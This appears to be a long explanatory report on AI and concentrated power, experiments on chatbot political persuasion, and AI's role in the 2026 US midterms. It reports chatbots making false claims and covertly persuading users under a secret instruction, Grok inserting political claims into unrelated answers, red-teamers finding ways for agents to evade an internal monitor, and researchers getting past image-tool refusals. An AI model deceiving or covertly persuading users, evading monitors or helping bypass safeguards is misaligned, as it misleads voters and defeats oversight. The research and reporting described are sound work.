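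Some people argue that concentrated power might be the lesser evil. A developer without rivals would not need to cut corners on safety, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours answers that regulation and international agreements could reduce those dangers too. It adds that a contest to become the only developer could be reckless, because so much would depend on winning.

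### How leaders could misuse the warning

A warning about coups could also help someone prepare one. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong summary of the Forethought report, one reader described a "cynical world" in which leaders respond by "installing your own allies" to run or supervise AI companies. Those leaders would be trying to make sure that their own side carried out a takeover, more than trying to prevent one. Leaders who believed the warning might also race harder against China. The reader raised this as something to consider and did not endorse it.

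Another commenter replied that such a strategy is a bad bet even for selfish people, because only one small group can win, any one person is very unlikely to be in it, and allies can turn on each other. The commenter thought it safer to join with everyone else to prevent a takeover. The first reader agreed but pointed out that leaders often fail to see this, as when the United States and the Soviet Union kept supporting dictators of doubtful loyalty during the Cold War.

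The reply shows that cooperation is wise, but not that it will happen. 80,000 Hours shares the concern, and warns that talk of power grabs could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power. It recommends working on measures that are hard to misuse. One way to identify such measures is to ask whether they also limit the people who propose them. An independent audit for hidden loyalties would limit a government's friends as much as its enemies, but putting its trusted allies in charge of an AI company would not.

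### The proposed safeguards and what exists of them

Forethought wants developers to train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup or with hidden loyalties. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which sets out the principles Anthropic uses in training, includes a firm rule against helping any group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic makes the request. The rule requires Claude to refuse as a soldier might refuse to join a coup, although a written rule does not guarantee how a model will behave. The constitution covers the Claude models on general release, while Forethought is most concerned about systems that only a few insiders can use.

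The report recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers and ensure that no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. It also suggests that contracts could restrain governments, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. The Anthropic dispute shows how weak this protection can be when the government can blacklist the supplier.

The technical proposals include audits of a model's training data and inner workings, records of how staff use AI inside the company, and security that even the chief executive cannot bypass. Researchers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to evade the system, and that when the tests began it did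 not cover reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI says that it now monitors all such training of its most capable models. This monitoring is meant to catch AI that disobeys the company. Catching an executive who misuses obedient AI is a different task, and the executive may have authority over the people who read the records.

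Forethought also asks for more openness about what AI systems can do and protection for whistleblowers. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers since January 2026, and New York will impose similar duties to publish plans and report incidents from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

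At the federal level, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026. A critical commentary, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), reports that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Forethought recommends a strong and independent board, which could restrain a chief executive. The board would be a much weaker restraint if its directors had reason to go along with the executive's plans.

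The report admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that other powerful people would resist and that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. This is plausible for someone who would be tempted by sole control of a superhuman system but would not work for years to get it. It is less reassuring about a determined head of state with a loyal party.

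### Models that never leave the company

Safety concerns may already be increasing AI companies' exclusive access to powerful models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer think the strongest are safe to release. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

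The employees are acting out of caution, but the result could be the imbalance that Forethought describes, in which a few companies use systems that nobody outside can match. Keeping models private also weakens the reassurance that the leading companies are close together, because public models are poor evidence of the gap between private ones.

Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model that they use themselves. That would end the imbalance, but it would also force companies to sell models that their employees consider too dangerous to release. Forethought would instead give dangerous capabilities to several trusted groups, such as auditors, government bodies and legislators from all the major political parties, and have more than one of them monitor how the capabilities are used. Hadshar likewise wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have frontier AI, so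 that the executive branch is not the only part of the state with access to it. These proposals would somewhat increase the risk of leaks but reduce the risk that one group gains an advantage that others cannot counter.

Outside evaluators have recently gained a closer view of the internal models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

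These arrangements make it harder for a company to conceal how capable its internal models are, one of Forethought's greatest fears, but they give the evaluators no power to stop anything. Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can penalise the bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. Both companies entered these agreements voluntarily, so they could presumably end them, though an evaluator's sudden departure would alert outsiders.

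## Experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

In a typical experiment on political persuasion by chatbots, researchers ask people for their views, assign some of them at random to a chatbot that argues for a position, and then ask everyone again. More than 100,000 people have taken part in such experiments since the autumn of 2024. When people agree to discuss politics with a leading chatbot, their opinions often move by several points on a 100-point scale. In November 2026 a field experiment found a far smaller effect when people used a chatbot for their own purposes and it inserted arguments into the conversation.

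### The *Science* and *Nature* studies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*), one of two large studies that appeared in December 2025, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The models argued for 707 positions. On average they moved people 9.4 points towards the position, or 15.2 points if the person had started out disagreeing.

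A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The other study tested persuasion about candidates in real elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, ran their first experiment with about 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, opposition voters shifted by about ten points. The effect was smallest in the American race, where voters had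 probably already made up their minds about both candidates.

These are large effects for politics. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But the participants had volunteered for a study and knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Outside a study, they could have ended the chat or heard opposing arguments soon afterwards.

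### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than how models were trained after the initial stage. In the *Science* study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training raised persuasion by about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after that stage, differed by 3.5 points.

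Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to about nine, matching a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. A small group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large company's permission. The same method added less than one point to the effect of the leading commercial models.

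The instructions given to the model also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average, which is evidence against many writers' fear that chatbots would persuade by tailoring arguments to each voter.

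The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained much of the difference in persuasion between conditions. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the *Nature* study, forbidding the chatbot to use facts cut its effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland.

### Why accuracy fell

Many of the chatbots' claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 466,769 claims and judged 81% accurate, using a language model whose ratings they had checked against those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use plenty of information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

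They also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Persuasion rises by 69%, but the number of false claims each person reads rises about sevenfold.

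The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government institute where several of the researchers work, suggests that models asked for more and more facts may make false claims because they run out of reliable ones. These claims still damage shared reality, because someone who discusses housing policy with a chatbot may leave with six or seven new false beliefs about it, whichever side they end up on.

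In all three countries in the *Nature* study, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told them to keep to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge. Gordon Pennycook, one of the study's senior authors, compares the result to the frequent finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information.

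### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a well-informed person with nine minutes to argue can be as persuasive as a chatbot. It compares leading models with several groups of people across 18,978 text conversations. One group consisted of debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

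| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote more and made more claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

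The AI normally answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it supplied more information. The data fit three explanations for this effect. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Participants also had little defence against false claims, because their sense that the other party had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

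Most of the effect wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Someone who wanted a lasting change in public opinion would have to keep talking to people.

### From opinions to actions

The same team tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers each asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by just under 7 pence.

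Persuading people to take political action appears to require different methods from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategies. With so few conditions, the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

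Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their opinions and the worst for getting them to sign a petition. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A campaign could therefore use AI to get its own supporters to act without changing anyone's mind, and an opinion poll would not detect the effect. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the experiments did not measure whether anyone voted.

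### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025 and compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. Chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state tuition (the lower fees that state colleges charge residents) by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, while an advertisement raised it by 5.9. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers adjusted a figure from an earlier study.

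Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least. The results also complicate the explanation based on facts, because the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in the *Science* study made no difference overall. They made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. How a given model responds to a request to argue from evidence may matter more than how the request is worded.

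The comparison also favours chatbots in one respect, because the researchers paid people to take part in conversations that typically contained more than 600 words from the chatbot. An advertisement takes under a minute and reaches viewers who never asked for it. The experiments measure how much a conversation persuades someone who has it, but a campaign or company also needs to know how many people would have one without being paid.

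### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service. It ran on two commercial-grade models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and offered web search, voice mode and other features of well-known chatbots. The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 3,160 people entered the experiment after using the service for four weeks.

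From August to September 2026, a group of 1,422 participants used a version of the chatbot with a secret instruction. The other 1,738 used an unmodified version, and 632 of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. All participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, about whatever they liked.

The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional government payment to every person. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it fits naturally into conversations about work, money or automation. The chatbot's secret instruction was to argue against the participant's own view in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted. For example, an opponent of UBI who asked about losing a job to automation might have read a brief argument for UBI.

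| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average, and here it was about 1.4 points on the five-point scale. If 100 people stood in order of their support for UBI, with most of them bunched near the middle, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would move the middle person past one or two others, and a shift of 0.36 would move that person past about 14.

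The hidden effect is so small that the experiment could barely detect it, with a plausible range of zero to 0.069 standard deviations. For the one-point change in support for the monthly payment, the plausible range is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true change could be zero.

### Why the hidden effect was so small

One reason is that many participants never saw the message. After five weeks, only a third of those using the modified chatbot had seen it mention UBI. The researchers then added an economic news story and conversation suggestions to everyone's home page, which increased the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot brought up UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations.

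If the other 40% were unaffected, the whole average effect came from the people who saw the message. Dividing 0.034 by 0.6 gives about 0.057 standard deviations per exposed person. The researchers' estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068, because they counted only people to whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side. The secret instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points.

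By either figure, one open conversation had five or six times the effect that the hidden messages had on people who saw them. Low exposure therefore explains only part of the tenfold gap. Both models were capable of persuasion, since they substantially changed opinions on UBI in a separate test with open conversations. A passing remark in an answer about something else is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. Repetition did not obviously help. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions changed no more.

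Timing may account for some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a participant might have seen the hidden message weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect had faded as quickly as those in the *Science* study, about 0.14 standard deviations would have remained after a month. That is still at least twice the effect of the hidden messages on those who saw them, but the gap is much narrower than in the reported figures. The effect was also larger, at 0.099, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours, although Velez and colleagues warn against treating that comparison as causal.

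### A campaign's chatbot and a chatbot's owner

The results have different implications for a campaign than for a company that owns a popular chatbot, because a campaign has to persuade voters to start a conversation and stay in it. The company already has the users and can change what the chatbot tells all of them by editing one instruction.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments. The episode showed that a widely used chatbot can push a political claim on people who asked about something else. It did not show that anyone believed the claim, and the insertions were so crude that they were easy to notice. The field experiment tested a subtler version of this.

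A weak effect on many people can outweigh a strong effect on a few. Suppose a campaign gets 1% of voters to have an open conversation, and support among them rises by 21 points. Support among all voters rises by 0.21 points, and some of that will fade before polling day. If 40% of voters instead use a chatbot whose owner slips in the same argument, and support among them rises by one point, support among all voters rises by 0.4 points. This is only an illustration, since the shares of voters are invented and the one-point effect may really be zero. But a very small effect on each person can still matter to a country, particularly in a close vote.

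A chatbot's owner also has an advantage that the experiments did not measure, because its users encounter no opposing chatbot in the same conversation. Rival campaigns, by contrast, can use equally good models, so their efforts will partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues argue in their study of expert persuaders that even if every campaign had equal access to the best AI, power could pass to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, but they too would depend on the suppliers' rules.

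Velez and colleagues expect commercial pressure to restrain chatbot owners, because a company whose chatbot argues more forcefully will be easier to catch and will lose customers. Their evidence is mixed. Participants with the modified chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as other participants trusted theirs, and sent about as many messages. People who rely on a chatbot for work might put up with a lot of bias before they stop using it.

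Outside checks look more promising. Hidden persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so an auditor can ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. Persuasion would be harder to detect if the owner targeted only some users, such as those in one region or with particular views, because the auditor's test accounts might never receive the slanted answers.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

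Chatbots can also repair shared reality by changing minds with facts. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review that Velez and colleagues cite. That is somewhat more than the effect of the open conversation about UBI, though the two measure different things. Waldron describes another experiment in which the chatbot's arguments still worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the arguments matter more than any special trust in machines.

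Other researchers have used AI to make people believe conspiracy theories rather than doubt them. A chatbot can also correct only believers who agree to discuss the theory with it, and the people who most need correcting may be the least likely to agree. Whether persuasive AI leaves the public better informed depends on how accurate it is and on what it replaces, since much ordinary political advertising is also selective or misleading.

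### What the field experiment leaves open

The experiment tested only one issue over eight weeks. A chatbot's owner could slant answers on taxes, crime, immigration and foreign policy at once, so that nearly every user would see some slanted answers. It is unclear whether small shifts on several issues would add up to a change in party preference. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad slant would give auditors more chances to notice it. They also expect smaller effects on issues where people already hold firm opinions.

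The experiment also doesn't show what happens over years. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, but people may come to trust a chatbot more after long use. The researchers planned to question participants again four weeks later but dropped the plan because the first effect was so small. They also gave the chatbot a restrained instruction, whereas a determined company could train a model to persuade, as in the *Science* study, or give it biased sources.

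The largest gap concerns people who go to a chatbot for political advice. In one week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 of the 250,000 conversations in Anthropic's sample, were requests for a voting recommendation. Low shares of conversations can still involve many people. If election questions were spread evenly, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a one in three chance of raising the subject at least once in eight weeks. In practice, the questions probably come from a smaller group who follow politics closely and are hard to persuade. But a person who asks how to vote has started the kind of open conversation that moved opinions most, and Velez and colleagues did not test the effect of a slanted answer.

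## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 decided which party would control Congress. Campaigns had bought very few AI-made advertisements in 2024, although, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts had warned that it would be the "first AI election". In 2026 campaigns bought many, foreign operations posted fake videos, and some voters asked chatbots their questions. Journalists and researchers documented much of this material, but nobody has measured how many votes it changed.

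### Advertisements and campaign chatbots

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times the roughly $60,000 spent in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. About 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. The total is a poor measure of deception because it includes advertisements that used AI only to replace stock footage.

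By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose their use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (Reuters, 2026) describes an advertisement from the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm in which an AI-generated Talarico calls radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Daniel Dale of CNN reports that the fake Talarico speaks for more than a minute, longer than in any of the group's earlier AI advertisements. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reports that another group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six AI-made advertisements mocking Talarico. One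 shows him as a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". Most viewers would probably recognise the preacher as satire, but the Republican advertisement looks like real footage.

Campaigns also used chatbots to talk to voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that these chatbots may give false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. For example, a chatbot might text a voter that the candidate will keep the local hospital open. Only that voter would see the message, so opponents couldn't rebut it as they could a television advertisement, and the candidate might never learn of the promise.

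### What companies and officials reported about foreign operations

In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped a group of Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 news stories under their names. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the stories were good enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The operation targeted small and medium-sized outlets around the world, not only in the US.

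Russian operations targeted the midterms directly. *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*, by the social network analysis company Graphika, covers one week in September. Fake or repurposed accounts on X posted videos accusing at least nine Democratic politicians, including Talarico, of corruption and other misconduct. Some clips imitated the BBC, CNN or Politico, and others showed celebrities apparently promoting the slogan #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. Graphika found that some of the celebrity clips used authentic footage with added text, which doesn't require AI, although Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes the celebrity clips as deepfakes.

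Two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, said that a US intelligence report also described Russia using AI to spread disinformation. The report is classified, so the public can't check their account. According to Meduza, the intelligence agencies had found no proven attempt to hack election systems or campaign networks. *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reports that Kremlin-backed groups were mostly renewing tactics from earlier elections.

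The federal government had meanwhile withdrawn much of its help. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that the main federal cybersecurity agency no longer gave election officials the training and free services it once had. Companies, academics and fact-checkers did most of the public work of exposing fakes.

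### How a false accusation came to look confirmed

The fake video about Talarico was built around two facts: he taught English at Rhodes Middle School in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013, and Zyon Lewis was one of his pupils. As an adult, Lewis had a Facebook page with photographs of himself.

*Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026), a commentator's blog post, gives the most detailed account of how the video spread. According to the post, someone opened an X account in Lewis's name in September 2026. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, the account posted two videos in which a man calling himself Lewis accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him in 2012.

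About 15 marketing bots reposted the accusation, which made it look popular. Larger political accounts then shared it, including one with more than 185,000 followers. Anyone who looked into Talarico's past would have found that he had taught at the school at that time. The video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account.

The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested AI tools from Google and Microsoft by asking them about the allegation. Both Gemini, which Google makes, and Copilot, which Microsoft makes, passed on the false story, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results, and it cited pages that did not mention the accusation.

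A truthful answer would have been that an unverified account had posted an accusation and no established news outlet had reported it. But the story was less than a day old, so there was no rebuttal to find. Researchers call a subject on which reliable information does not yet exist a data void. Whoever publishes first on such a subject supplies most of what a search can find. Data voids will become more common if fewer people are paid to report and check the news.

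Careful voters were especially vulnerable. Someone who doubted the video and checked it with Gemini and Copilot would have seemed to have three sources, but all three traced back to one fabrication. Because this was a correlated failure across two competing companies, comparing their products would have made a voter more confident in the false claim.

The correction came later that day. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports a phone call with the real Lewis, who said, "I've looked at it, and it's not me," and added that Talarico had been a great teacher and had never abused him. A detection tool rated the two videos 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Lewis's denial is much better evidence than those scores, because such tools make mistakes, but it was available only because the forgers impersonated a real former pupil.

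Graphika and other researchers linked the videos to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a very similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared the group's earlier work, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The Russian embassy did not respond to a request for comment and has denied interfering in past elections. A week after the first post, copies of the video were still online, some with hundreds of shares.

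It is unclear whether Storm-1516 reached the AI tools deliberately or by chance. Google and Microsoft did not reply to NewsGuard and have not said how many people asked about Talarico in those hours, so it is unknown how many saw the false answers.

### The Brennan Center's tests

Between February and August 2026 the Brennan Center tested whether AI tools would help with election disinformation. Ahmed, who took part, describes three kinds of test:

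| What researchers asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a false claim about elections | All six chatbots declined, even when pressed |
| A deceptive image, video or recording | Every tool produced convincing fakes |
| A judgement on whether a fake was authentic | Most chatbots got it wrong, even on images they had made |

The first test drew on the social media feeds of people who deny election results. The chatbots made only small errors. Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

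This good result is compatible with the Talarico failure. Claims about rigged voting machines are years old and fact-checkers have rebutted them many times, so a chatbot can reject them all and still repeat an accusation made the day before. New accusations matter most in the last two weeks of a campaign.

The fakes included a person stuffing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to bypass. When the researchers asked the video and image tool Runway for a picture of someone tampering with ballots, it produced the scene with ordinary letters instead. They then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots when asked. One version of ChatGPT refused to remove a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" mark from a fake government memo, but a faster version removed it.

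In October the researchers repeated the image requests on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only OpenAI had really improved, as ChatGPT now answered with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting, with some garbled text, after refusing the same request in April.

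A new California law requires AI companies to attach data about an image's origin and to offer free detection tools. After it took effect, the researchers retested the chatbots, which still failed to spot AI-made images. Voters therefore can't rely on a chatbot to tell them whether a picture is real. The tests show what the chatbots will do when a researcher tries to misuse them, but don't measure how many people did so.

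Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it, by giving wrong answers to ordinary questions about voting. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, which found that 92% to 95% of answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate. Accuracy was lower in Spanish. They also cite a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults, or about 21 million people, said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one practical question, an error rate of 5% to 8% would have produced between 1 million and 1.7 million wrong answers. Many of those errors would be harmless, but a wrong deadline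 can keep someone from voting.

### The forecast of AI personas that fake agreement

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026 by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, warns of groups of AI-controlled personas that have lasting identities, coordinate towards a goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. These personas could join a local forum months before an election and support one another in different words, unlike older bots, which are easy to find because they repeat the same text.

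People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to have reached it independently, so fake agreement can persuade them even when the arguments are poor. If 40 residents were evenly split in an online discussion of a new school tax, 20 fake personas arguing for it would raise apparent support from half to two-thirds.

Published reports on the midterms describe nothing this sophisticated. The bots that spread the Talarico video only reposted it. The celebrity clips had many views but almost no likes or reposts, so they did not look popular to anyone who checked. Iran's seven invented journalists came closest because they had names and a body of work, but human operatives ran them and used ChatGPT as a writing aid.

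That is only moderately reassuring, because investigators usually find a network when its accounts copy text or post at the same time, and a well-made swarm would avoid both. People also see bots where there may be none. After strikes on data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, viral posts claimed that accounts supporting Donald Trump's movement and two European parties had fallen silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline. The bots may have run on other computers, or many of the accounts may have belonged to real people whose opponents preferred to think they were bots.

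### Why a flood of fakes may change little

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI and false content are overblown. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, and their spread is limited by demand. A small minority of people consume most of them, usually because they distrust mainstream sources or want support for their existing views. Producing more stories with AI would not give these people more time to read them. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay apply similar reasoning to elections, where voters have settled loyalties and hear from many competing sources.

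Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Meduza reports that Bloomberg found bots had inflated the view counts of the fake celebrity clips. A clip could reach 200,000 views in an hour and then abruptly stop gaining them. The Talarico video came from a different network, and one post of it passed 1.3 million views. Even if each view had come from a different registered voter in Texas, the post would have reached only about 7% of the state's registered voters, and many viewers must have lived elsewhere or watched more than once.

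The video's view count is also a poor measure of how many votes it affected. Suppose 200,000 Texan voters saw it, 10% of them believed it, and 5% of the believers changed their vote or stayed at home. The video would then have affected 1,000 votes. All three figures are guesses. If each were three times too high, the video would have affected about 37 votes, and if each were three times too low, 27,000.

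The Bulwark's opinion piece *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops* cites a poll as evidence that such videos fail. A week after Republicans released a deepfake of Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer during a government shutdown, 52% of voters blamed Trump and congressional Republicans for the shutdown and 42% blamed Democrats. This is weak evidence because nobody knows how voters would have answered without the video.

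The argument from demand also has gaps. It fits people who go looking for false stories, but a voter who asks Gemini about an accusation wants the truth and may trust the answer because it comes from a familiar product. Paid advertising doesn't depend on demand either, since $187 million can put ads in front of people who never asked for them. A conversation with a persuasive chatbot can move opinions by several points, but few people seem to have had one about the midterms. I think the sceptics are probably right about most of the fake material, but less clearly right about false answers from trusted tools.

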